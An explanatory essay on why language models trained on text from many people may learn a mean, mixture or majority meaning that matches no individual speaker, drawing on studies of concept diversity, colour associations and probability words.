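# When a language model learns an average meaning that matches no speaker

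## How an average can match no one and still be the best single guess

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives each possible next word a probability. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models, which developers train in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text by many authors, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant, often using people's judgments of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers the way those people would. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Annotators are the people who make such comparisons or who label texts as hateful or harmless.

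Both stages pool people who differ. *IDIOLEX* (2026) recounts that the linguist Bernard Bloch coined "idiolect" in 1948 for the language of a single speaker at a single time. A speech community is a group of people whose idiolects overlap, so that they use a word in more or less the same way. The linguist Salikoko Mufwene compares a communal language to a species and an idiolect to an individual organism, an analogy that *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) extends to language models. On this view, "English" describes a population of speakers, each with an idiolect. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) express a similar idea mathematically in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, where they treat a community's language as a probability distribution over a great many exchanges, each between one speaker and one listener.

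Researchers often ignore these differences. In *CALaMo*, Pannitto and Herbelot (2023) point out that researchers average their annotators' ratings and then grade a system against the average, and that the large text collections used to test language models combine the habits of thousands of writers. They call evaluation against an "average speaker" unsatisfactory. A model built from pooled data often corresponds to no real person, but that alone does not mean it misrepresents everyone. Pooled data also need not produce an average.

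### What training does with disagreement

Suppose two communities of equal size use the same word for a quantity, but it means about 10 in one community and about 50 in the other. A system has to learn the word's meaning from uses in both communities, with no sign of who is speaking. The meaning it learns depends on its training objective, the rule that sets the penalty for a wrong answer.

Suppose a system must answer with one number, and the penalty is the square of the error. A guess of 10 has no penalty with the first community and a penalty of 40² = 1,600 with the second, for an average of 800. A guess of 30 has a penalty of 20² = 400 with either. The average penalty for a guess g is (g − 30)² + 400, which is lowest when g is 30. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) derived the general result that a neural network trained on squared error learns to output the average of the target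 values for each input, given enough data and a flexible enough network. This average is a mean target, and here it is 30, a quantity that nobody in either community has in mind.

Bishop also saw that the average of several correct values need not be correct. A robot arm with two joints can usually reach a given point with its elbow bent either way, but averaging the joint angles of the two solutions puts the hand somewhere else. Bishop's remedy was a network that outputs a distribution with several peaks. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) applies that remedy, for the same reason, to a recent kind of network that learns without labels.

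The best single guess depends on how errors are penalized. If the penalty is the size of the error rather than its square, the best guess is the median, the value with half the population on either side, and with two equal communities every number from 10 to 50 does equally well. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much the choice of penalty can matter by simulating three forecasters of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process behind the prices and always predicted the true mean, an "optimist" always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared-error score, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and on error relative to the forecast the optimist came first. Gneiting concludes that a request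 for the "best" prediction has no definite meaning until somebody names the error measure or the feature of the distribution they want. The same is true of any claim that an average is the best single guess about a population of speakers.

Pretraining uses a different penalty, called cross-entropy. The model divides probability among the possible next words, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. In the example, half the uses come from each community, so if the model gives "10" probability p and "50" probability 1 − p, the average penalty is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 0.69. A model that put 98% on "30" and 1% on each of the other two would have an average penalty of 4.6. The halfway answer therefore has a much higher penalty than a mixture, which gives each community's answer a probability equal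 to that community's share of the uses.

Bishop's paper also calls this outcome an average, which can be confusing, but here the network averages codes for the answers rather than the quantities themselves. If we code the answer "10" as (1, 0) and "50" as (0, 1), the average code over the population is (½, ½), which gives the share of each answer. This keeps the two communities distinct, while averaging the quantities would merge them. A language model treats words as separate entries in a list, so for this purpose "30" does not lie between "10" and "50".

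Software can turn a mixture into an answer by drawing the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case many repeated answers reproduce the mixture. It can also choose the most likely word every time, which Bishop notes makes the fewest errors when all errors are equally bad. This second rule replaces the mixture with a third target, the majority's meaning. If the first community makes up 60% of speakers, the answer is always 10, and the other 40%'s meaning never appears in the output, even though the model has learned their share exactly.

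| What the objective rewards | Target | Two equal communities | 60% say 10, 40% say 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared error | Mean | 30 | 26 |
| Smallest absolute error | Median | Anything from 10 to 50 | 10 |
| High probability for the word that came next | Mixture | 10 and 50, half each | 10 with 60%, 50 with 40% |
| Fewest wrong answers | Majority | A tie | 10 |

Every entry in the table lies between 10 and 50. If a system answered 70, no mean, mixture or majority could explain it, and the cause would have to be something else, perhaps post-training. This is a simple way to check any claim that a model "averages" people, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the answers that went into it.

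### The composite respondent

When there is more than one question, the majority answers can also form a combination that no one gave. Three people answer three yes-or-no questions. One answers yes-yes-no, another yes-no-yes, and the last no-yes-yes. Each question gets two yeses, so the majority pattern is yes-yes-yes. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) uses this example for what voting theorists call the paradox of multiple elections. The majority pattern is a composite respondent, a set of answers assembled question by question from different people.

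*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that with three propositions, the winning combination of yes and no can even be the one with the fewest votes of all eight possibilities. The paper also reports a set of California ballot propositions on which no voter was on the winning side of every one.

A language model can produce a composite even if it has learned the population perfectly. If someone asks it the three questions in three separate conversations and takes the most likely answer each time, they will get yes-yes-yes. The model has the right shares for every question, but because the conversations are separate, no answer takes the others into account.

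In the example, the composite represents the people behind it fairly well. Yes-yes-yes agrees with each of the three on two questions out of three, while any two of them agree with each other on only one. But a composite doesn't always do this well. Suppose that five people answer three questions. Two say yes to everything, and the other three each say yes to only one question, a different one for each person. Each question again has a majority for yes, three to two, but three of the five people now disagree with the outcome on two of the three questions and would have preferred its exact opposite. This is Anscombe's paradox, which *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) examines for voters who care more about some issues than others. The composite still has the most agreement in total, with nine matching answers out of fifteen against six for its opposite,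 but that agreement is spread unevenly, since two people match it on every question and the other three match it on only one.

### Inferring the speaker from the text

The examples so far have assumed that the system cannot tell who is speaking. That assumption is usually false for pretrained language models, which is the main reason to doubt that pretraining averages people at all. The text a model continues contains evidence about its author, such as spelling, topic, opinions already expressed, and how the author used related words a paragraph earlier. A model has to use that evidence to predict well.

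In the example of 10 and 50, suppose a certain spelling is four times as common in the first community as in the second. If that spelling appears earlier in the text, the odds that the writer belongs to the first community rise from even to four to one, and the best prediction for the disputed word gives "10" a probability of 80%. Two more independent clues of the same strength raise the odds to 64 to one. By then the model is in effect continuing text by a member of the first community, and the mixture it learned from the whole population hardly affects the output.

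Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, even where they conflicted. Each article had a single author and consisted of ten propositions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote what. Of the new articles it generated, 31% fitted an author of the first type, 33% fitted an author of the second, and the remaining 36% were possible only for an author who believed everything. These shares are close to the thirds in the training data, so the network had not blended the authors into one. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state midway through an article. That state also affected what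 the network generated next. When Andreas set it to the average state for articles of the first type, 89% of the output fitted that type.

A model can therefore learn to be consistent within a document even when the documents in its training data contradict one another. Andreas concludes that it makes no sense to ask what such a model as a whole believes, because beliefs belong only to the authors it imitates in a given context.

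The toy world is much tidier than the web, as Andreas acknowledges. The article also describes an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit of the network came to track whether a review was favourable. It predicted the verdict of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. But Andreas opens with a failure by a version of GPT-3. Given a sentence whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, the model continued that she always made it for them as a child, which no coherent author would write. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but a model still separates the mixture into speakers only as far as it detects the clues in a text and stays consistent with them.

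A model can also separate meanings only as far as it has clues. Cheng and Cotterell split a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means into the part that context would remove and the part that remains even when the listener knows the whole context. Context here includes the earlier conversation and the speaker's identity. In the example of 10 and 50, the word alone leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, and knowing the community removes nearly all of it. They prove that without this knowledge, any system can recover the intended meaning only up to a certain rate, however much text it has learned from. A short question to a chatbot, in standard spelling and with no history, is close to this worst case, because the model has little to go on except each meaning's share of its training data and whatever post-training has added.

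Post-training may add something quite different from an average. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reviews the evidence and argues that a given model's output has a stable linguistic profile, distinct enough to be called an idiolect, though the chapter warns against taking the word as a claim about personhood. If that is right, an assistant resembles one more speaker, whose habits may or may not be close to the average of everyone else's.

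### How far people lie from their own average

When a model does give a single averaged answer, it matters how far that answer is from those of the people it represents. An exact result about this distance favours the average.

Describe each person by a list of numbers, one for each trait or answer, and measure the distance between two people by adding up the squared differences. Let X be the list of a person picked at random, Y the list of a second person picked independently, and m the mean of the population. Since X − Y is the same as (X − m) − (Y − m), squaring gives

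|X − Y|² = |X − m|² + |Y − m|² − 2 (X − m)·(Y − m).

When we average over all possible choices of X and Y, the first two terms on the right each become the variance, V, because both people come from the same population. The last term becomes zero, because deviations from the mean average to zero and the two people are chosen independently. The total is 2V, so the mean squared distance from a random person to the average is exactly half the mean squared distance between two random people.

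The average squared distance from the population to any one person is V, the average squared distance to the mean, plus that person's own squared distance from the mean. So no member of the population can be a better guess than the mean, and a member picked at random has, on average, twice the average squared error. In the example of the two communities, two random speakers belong to the same community half the time, at a squared distance of 0, and to different communities the other half, at 1,600. The average is 800, twice the squared distance of 400 from each speaker to the mean.

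This can be true even though nobody is near the mean. In *The "Average Man"?*, a technical note for the US Air Force, Daniels (1952) looked for average men among 4,063 flying personnel. He used ten body measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as roughly average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that usually included 25% to 30% of the group. By this standard, 1,055 men were average in height. Of those, 302 were also average in chest circumference, and 143 of the 302 were also average in sleeve length. Only 28 men were average on all of the first five measurements, and none were average on all ten. The psychologists Tucker and Messick later gave a similar warning about the "average person" in studies of judgment.

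No man was average on all ten measurements because the chances of being average on each one multiply. If the measurements had been independent, Daniels's figures imply that the first five would have left about six men, and that the chance of finding even one man who was average on all ten would have been around 1%. Body measurements are somewhat correlated (tall men tend to have long arms), so 28 men remained after the fifth instead of six. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with slightly wider bands in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*. They found three people who were average on every measurement among 6,068 US military personnel, all of them men, and none among 2,391 civilians. The military sample had about twice as many men as women, and the pooled average eliminated the women sooner, so a mean over unequal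 groups can also lie closer to one of them.

With enough traits, almost no one is near the mean, yet almost everyone is closer to it than to any other person. The course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* give the result for independent traits that follow a bell curve, each measured in standard deviations. With d such traits, nearly everyone is about √d from the mean, and two people are about √(2d) apart. For 100 traits, those distances are about 10 and 14.

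This defence of the average can fail in two ways. First, squared distance may be the wrong measure of harm. If a guess is useful only when it comes within 5 of what the speaker meant, then 30 is useless to everyone, while 10 is right for half the population. With misunderstood words and robot arms, too, a near miss can be useless.

Populations can also fall into clusters. The 100 traits in the course notes vary independently, so no one has close neighbours, but speakers in the two communities do. Suppose that speakers within each community differ a little, with a standard deviation of 3. The overall mean then has an average squared error of 409, of which 400 comes from the gap between the communities and 9 from differences within them. The overall mean is still the best single number for someone who knows nothing about the speaker, but guessing the mean of each speaker's own community would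 reduce the error to 9.

Part of any measured disagreement is noise. Suppose people give their settled answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and mistakenly give the opposite answer the other 10%. Someone asked twice would give the same answer 82% of the time (81% from two settled answers and 1% from two mistakes). Two people with identical views would match each other at the same rate. Researchers call the rate at which people repeat their own answers retest reliability. Without it, they cannot tell whether an average has blended two real positions or merely cancelled out mistakes, in which case it may represent everyone very well.

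### Two readers of the same sentence

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) shows several of these effects in audiobook recordings. People reading the same sentence aloud do not all emphasise the same words. Software had sorted every word in the recordings into three levels of emphasis, based on pitch, loudness and length. For 143 utterances, 1,906 words in all, the data included a second speaker reading the same text.

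The two readers gave a word the same level of emphasis 64.2% of the time. A model that received only the text, with a classifier trained on hundreds of other readers, agreed with each of them more often than that, matching one on 67.4% of words and the other on 70.6%. This can happen when readers vary independently. If each reader stresses a certain word 80% of the time, the two will match on it 68% of the time, but always guessing "stressed" will match each of them 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that the text model predicts something like the reading that speakers have in common, though its advantage is modest and the sample is small.

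A model that received the recording matched the reader in it on 80.3% of words. It matched the other reader on only 65.8%, which is about how well the two people matched each other. Evidence about the individual had moved the prediction away from the common reading and towards one person's, much as earlier text does for the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia. Some of the remaining error is noise in the labels. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the labelling software again on the same recordings, with new markings of where each word begins and ends, they got the original level for 91.4% of words. This retest covered only the software, so it doesn't show how consistently a person would read the same page on another day.

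The researchers also asked several chatbots and other language models directly which words a reader would emphasise, and these answers were worse than the common reading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the two readers on 59.1% and 58.7% of words, less often than the readers matched each other. Over the full test set, GPT-4o put the strongest emphasis on the last word of the utterance 81.4% of the time. In the recordings, readers did so 31.9% of the time. An average over readers would have stayed near that figure, as the classifiers trained on text did. The researchers think the chatbots instead followed a rule of thumb about where the main accent of a sentence goes.

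## Common nouns and colour associations

The two communities for whom a word meant 10 or 50 were imaginary. To test whether real words divide people similarly, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked Americans about ten common animals, such as finches, penguins and whales, and ten politicians, such as Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump.

Each of the 1,799 participants judged a single word. A participant assigned "finch" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals, twice each, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each choice.

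People repeated 88% of their own answers. If everyone had the same concept of a finch and differed only through slips, two different people would also match about 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report an average agreement between people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The disagreement is real, but the 50% figure can't be a plain match rate. When a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least ½, so a match rate of 33% is impossible. The main evidence for distinct concepts comes from an analysis that doesn't use this figure.

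### Sorting people by their answers

For each word, the researchers sorted people into groups whose members gave similar answers to the 36 questions. They used a statistical model that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. It assigns each possible sorting a probability based on how many groups it has and how well those groups predict the answers.

The rule for the number of groups is called the "Chinese restaurant process", named after the image of customers choosing tables. With the researchers' settings, someone who arrives after m others joins a group of size x with probability x/(m + 1) and starts a new group with probability 1/(m + 1), so large groups tend to grow and new ones become rarer. For 90 people, roughly the number who judged each word, the rule produces about five groups on average before the answers are taken into account.

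The answers then change these odds. If y of the n people in a group said that a penguin is more like a finch than a whale is, the model assigns a probability of (y + 0.16)/(n + 0.32) to the next member saying the same. The researchers chose 0.16 so that two members of a group match with probability (1 + 0.16)/(1 + 0.32) = 0.88, which is how often one person matches their own earlier answers. For someone who starts a new group, each answer has a probability of ½.

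Suppose a group has one member, and a second person is initially as likely to join it as to start a new one. Each matching answer multiplies the odds of joining by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.76, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.12/0.5, or about 0.24. The odds are even again at just under 26 matches out of 36. With 32 matches, about as many as two people with the same concept should have, the odds are more than 200,000 to one in favour of joining. With 24 matches, they are about 32 to one against.

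A program starts with everyone in one group, then removes one person at a time and reassigns them at random according to these odds. After many rounds, it settles on the groupings that fit best. The researchers ran 500 rounds and discarded the first 100.

A sample of 90 people will miss some rare concepts. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. In its basic form, the method adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups in the sample, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If four groups have one member and two groups have two, the method adds about four. The researchers used a version with a further correction.

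### How many concepts, and how many people share them

The samples contained 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Estimates for the whole population ranged from 5 to 50. The ranges were similar when the researchers removed the preference for fewer groups. The paper's abstract reports "at least ten to thirty" variants even for common nouns, which overstates the low end of the animal results.

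The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was only about 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. The differences were therefore not limited to a few rare variants outside one large group, which would hardly matter. For every politician, most pairs of people had measurably different concepts, though for some animals most pairs shared the same concept.

The chance that two people share a concept is a more reliable result than the number of concepts. The model assumes that everyone is equally consistent, and the researchers excluded no one, so a participant who clicked carelessly would fit no group well and might count as an extra concept. The species method magnifies this error. In the example above, eight single-member groups instead of four would raise the estimate of unseen concepts from 4 to 16. A few careless participants barely affect the chance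 of sharing a concept, because it depends mostly on the largest groups. Both results depend on the 88%, which the researchers measured within one session. If people partly remembered their first answers, that figure is too high, and the model will count some ordinary inconsistency as a difference in concepts.

In a second experiment, a thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about whether an animal or politician had each of 105 features. They again answered twice, and gave the same answer 86% of the time. This time the analysis found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting. The researchers acknowledge that some of these disagreements may be about the meaning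 of "graceful" or "interesting" and not about seals or Trump.

Participants were mostly unaware of how many others shared their answers. On average, they guessed that about two thirds of others agreed with them, whether almost nobody or as many as 80% did. Their estimates rose only for answers that nearly everyone gave. Even people whose answer almost no one else chose usually thought they were in the majority.

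### When is it safe to average?

Psychologists were looking for hidden groups of this kind sixty years earlier. In *An Individual Differences Model for Multidimensional Scaling*, Tucker and Messick (1963) proposed a way to check whether an average describes the people it summarizes. The researcher makes a table of similarity ratings, with a row for each pair of things and a column for each person, and counts the underlying patterns needed to reproduce the columns. If one pattern is enough, the average is adequate, but if several are needed, the researcher draws a separate map for each viewpoint, with similar things close together.

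Tucker and Messick's example used ratings of how much 20 political leaders differed in their political thinking. Messick had earlier averaged the ratings of 267 students who supported the Democrats and 464 who supported the Republicans, and the two groups' maps were almost identical. Tucker and Messick then picked 39 students from the same pool with contrasting political views and settled on three patterns. The evidence for exactly three is thin, because the sizes show no sharp break after the third. The first pattern had a size of 258,785, which is so large because it includes the overall level of the ratings. The next two had sizes of 3,381 and 2,525, and the rest trailed off from 1,909. Tucker and Messick also warn that people who merely use the rating scale differently can seem to have different viewpoints. The 2023 study avoids this problem because it used choices between two animals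 instead of a rating scale.

Some differences may also be smaller than separate maps suggest. *Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling* (Bloxom, 1968) describes a variant in which everyone shares one map but weights its axes differently. For instance, two people could know the same facts about penguins, but one could give more weight to where penguins live, which puts penguins near seals, and the other to their being birds, which puts penguins near chickens. The clustering model would place these two people in different groups, although it is debatable whether they mean different things by "penguin".

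Recent studies replace ratings with text. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine things, from plants to chess, in 100 to 150 characters. Software turned each definition into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, here of length one. Definitions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two vectors u and v is (1 − u·v)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Durstewitz and Buehler define a concept's sharedness as one minus the expected distance between the definitions of two randomly chosen people. Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket".

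They also calculate idiosyncrasy, the share of the variation in these distances that comes from some people being far from everyone else. It was between 65% and 73%, which they take as evidence that people have stable concepts of their own. But each person defined each thing only once, so an oddly worded definition that is far from all the others raises the figure, even if the person would have written a conventional one the next day. Another of their tests suggests that the vectors contain little personal information. The researchers used each person's definition to predict which of two descriptions that person would find more fitting. The predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when they used somebody else's definition.

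### Ten small models in 2024

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether language models reproduce this human variety. They used ten open models with 7 billion parameters each, which were small for the time and are far behind today's models. The models formed five pairs, and one model in each pair had additional post-training on human or AI preferences.

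The first task used data from an earlier study in which people twice chose the best match among 88 colours for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". For each word, the researchers compared internal variability, the distance between one person's two choices, with population variability, the average distance between different people's choices. Internal variability was generally smaller, so people had associations of their own. If everyone drew on the same set of associations, the two distances would be equal on average, because asking a second person would be no different from asking the first person again.

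The researchers calculate a single score by taking the absolute difference between each person's internal variability and the population's, dividing it by √2 and averaging the results. People scored 15.82. As printed, the formula doesn't always distinguish stable differences between people from indecision. Suppose that everyone associates a word with either red or blue, which are a distance D apart. If half the people always choose red and half always choose blue, internal variability is 0 and population variability is D/2, so the difference is D/2. If everyone instead tosses a coin each time, one person's two choices are either 0 or D apart, and the difference is again D/2 for every person. Averaging people's internal variability before taking the difference would solve the problem. The conclusion about people still holds, because it also follows from comparing internal and population variability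 directly, but the models' scores are harder to interpret.

No model reached the human score of 15.82. The researchers dropped two models that gave too many invalid answers, which left three complete pairs of models with and without the additional post-training. In most comparisons, the models with it scored about the same as their counterparts or lower. A regression estimated the difference at 0.495, which is small compared with the human score if both are in the same units. For abstract words such as "optimism", people chose many different colours, while the models kept to a few obvious ones, such as gold for "fame" and green for "jealousy". "Skin" was one of the exceptions, with people mostly choosing lighter tones and some models giving a wider range.

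Murthy and colleagues also put the questions about animals and politicians to 1,800 simulated participants per model. They created these participants by adding different text before the question or by raising the temperature, which makes less likely words more common in the output. Unrelated or scrambled sentences increased variety more than descriptions of a person did. The additional post-training again reduced variety slightly. According to the abstract, no model reached human diversity, but on this task a few models without that training did.

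The human baseline is also doubtful. The paper gives the probability that people have more than one concept of a word as 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, but Marti and colleagues found almost no chance that people share a single concept of any word. The paper's figures would fit the chance that two random people have different concepts, which was 30% to 86% for the animals and 67% to 87% for the politicians in the original study.

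The clustering model rarely found more than one concept among the simulated participants, even though they disagreed with one another at least as much as real people do. This is the most interesting result, and it doesn't depend on that baseline. Groups form when each person's answers are related. For example, someone who thinks of a penguin mainly as a sea creature will choose the seal over the robin and the whale over the chicken. If a simulated person's answers vary independently from one question to the next, there are no distinct points of view to separate, and everyone ends up in one loose group however much they disagree.

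### Asking the same model again

Experiments on larger models have found that repeated answers can also vary too little. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, compared 108 people with Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of those in the 2024 study. The people and the model rated a person's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is unusually able, while "even Mike can bake a cake" suggests the opposite. People gave the "only" sentences an average of 4.31. The model saw each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts and rated every "only" sentence 5 every time. On a subset of the sentences, its answers remained highly stable even when the researchers raised the temperature to 2. Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated runs of one model give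 noise around a single fixed judgment. The model's constant 5 is also higher than the human average, though it could be the most common human answer.

Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer versions. They showed 217 British participants pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "tomorrow" and "2morrow". Participants rated each tweet's formality and its writer's carefulness from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. The researchers then collected about as many answers from each model as from people. GPT-5's average ratings followed the human averages closely, with a correlation of 0.845, but its answers varied much less. The standard deviation of its formality ratings for a tweet was 6.7 on average, against 17.4 for people,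 and that of its age guesses was 1.5 years, against 8.1. The models' answers also did not reliably vary more on the tweets people disagreed about more.

Nguyen and Rosseel point out that prompting a model many times may be more like asking one person repeatedly than asking many people. If so, the 6.7 should be compared with the spread of one person's answers to the same question, which they did not measure. All twelve models had also gone through post-training, so a pretrained model might still contain the full mixture of human answers even if an assistant built from it always gives nearly the same one.

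If an assistant is like a single respondent, it may be a very typical one. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, used the same vector method to compare word associations from Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of people for 25 sensitive concepts. For 22 of the concepts, the model was closer on average to individual people than people were to each other. We should expect this from an answer near the centre, since people are closer on average to their mean than to one another. Distances between people varied about 3.4 times as much as distances between the model's repeated answers.

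The words "gender" and "addiction" showed no clear difference. "Suicide" was the only word for which the model was further from people than they were from each other. Its answers to that word were less typical than a random person's, and averaging can't explain them. The study covers one model and was meant to demonstrate the method.

### Words that most speakers only partly understand

Some philosophers would say that we shouldn't look for a word's meaning in what individual speakers have in mind, as we have done so far. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm", the word still referred to elms, because other people in the community could tell the trees apart. Putnam (1973) called this the division of linguistic labour and suggested that every community has words whose criteria only some of its speakers know.

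Tyler Burge made a related argument in 1979 about a patient who complains of arthritis in the thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. On Burge's account, the patient had been wrong about arthritis all along, rather than right about a private concept that includes thighs. Durstewitz and Buehler draw on Burge to distinguish a public concept from each person's private understanding of it, which can be partial or mistaken.

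If this is right, a model could match no speaker and still have the correct meaning. Xie and Alanwar (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They compare a language to a codebook that a community maintains together, though each person's associations with an entry are private and no two people's match exactly. A model trained on text can learn how the entries relate to one another without matching anyone's private associations.

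This defence works well for many animal words. People who think penguins are more like whales and people who think they are more like chickens will still point to the same birds, and both would presumably accept a zoologist's ruling on a doubtful case. A model whose similarity judgments fall between theirs can use "penguin" correctly.

Putnam and Burge appeal to the standard set by experts, not to an average across speakers. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 think arthritis can affect the thigh, and the other ten, including the doctors, know that it can't. The majority's answer is yes, and a mixture of everyone's answers is yes 90% of the time. But by the standard that the 90 themselves would accept, the answer is no. A model can give that answer only if it gives the experts more weight than their share of the speakers. It may well learn to do this, since text contains plenty of clues about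 who knows what, but then it is no longer averaging. Deference can therefore excuse a model for agreeing only with the experts, but not for learning a meaning between those of different speakers by blending them.

Deference also requires somebody to defer to. In Putnam's account, ordinary speakers can be vague about elms because they rely on structured cooperation with people who know the criteria and can check. When someone asks a chatbot what a word means, the chatbot takes the expert's place, and the existence of an expert whom the user never consults doesn't excuse its vagueness. The models may also influence the community's usage. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

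### Where there is no expert to ask

One way to tell whether a word has a public standard is to ask whether people would give up their answer if corrected, as Burge's patient does. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting such a correction about the colour of optimism, the gracefulness of seals, or whether Joe Biden is more like Barack Obama or Bernie Sanders. Nobody has special authority on these questions, so the differences between people aren't mistakes about a shared meaning. A model that always gives the same colour for "optimism" has one association among many, and the division of linguistic labour doesn't make it the right one.

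Sometimes there are experts, but they disagree. Marti and colleagues mention long-running disputes among biologists over "species", "gene" and "life", and Durstewitz and Buehler cite a study in which behavioural biologists could not agree on what counts as behaviour. A layperson who defers to biologists about "species" will get a different meaning depending on which biologist they ask. A model that merges the competing definitions may produce one that no biologist uses.

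This problem is worse because people don't realise that their concepts differ. Someone who assumes that two thirds of people share their concept has little reason to ask which sense a chatbot is using, or to tell it which one they mean.

Even so, people with different concepts usually manage to talk to each other. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that conversation may require only compatible concepts, not shared ones, because speakers adjust to each other. They admit that "compatible" can become so loose that it excludes nothing. Still, their idea suggests that a system serving many people could aim to work with each person's usage instead of finding the one correct meaning.

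Designers of computer interfaces once faced a simple form of this problem. Kabbach and Herbelot recount that when people had to name a computer function, their agreement on the word was only between 7% and 18%. If that is how often two people chose the same word, at most about 42% of them can have chosen any one word, because 0.42² is about 18%. A program that recognised only the most popular name for each command would therefore fail most of its users. It could instead accept many names, without having to decide which one was right.

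## What "possible" means as a probability

People can state what "likely" or "possible" means to them as a percentage, so two people who disagree can say how far apart they are, which is harder with a word like "penguin." We can also check whether the average percentage is one that readers give.

In the 1960s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 intelligence officers to assign numbers to expressions common in their reports. The officers' numbers varied (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022, *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*), and Kent proposed a fixed range for each expression. According to Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, Kent later regretted that the analysts had not simply used numbers.

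In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) compiled average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mainly of students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. They also found that "very" and negatives such as "un-" roughly halve the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of certainty, then "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%.

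Studies can report similar averages for a word even when people disagree about its meaning, because every study could contain the same mix of opposed readings. Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" because it had distinctly different meanings for different people.

### Are there two readings of "possible"?

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe two clusters of human answers for "possible", one near 0% and one near 50%. Someone who calls an outcome possible may mean only that nobody can rule it out, which fits the low cluster, or that it could go either way, which fits the higher one. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked people which outcomes they associate with words like "possible". Their title suggests that "possible" goes with the top of a range. Top scores tend to be rare,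 which may help explain the low answers.

Petridis and colleagues put the human mean at about 37. Suppose everyone in the low cluster says 5 and everyone in the high cluster says 50. If about 71% of people are in the high cluster, the mean is 37, and the closest answer anyone gives is 13 points away.

The evidence for two clusters is weaker than it looks. Petridis and colleagues also cite *Verbal probabilities*, but that 2019 study tested seven phrases from US intelligence guidelines, and "possible" is not one of them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%. That range excludes a cluster near zero, unless it covers group averages rather than individual answers.

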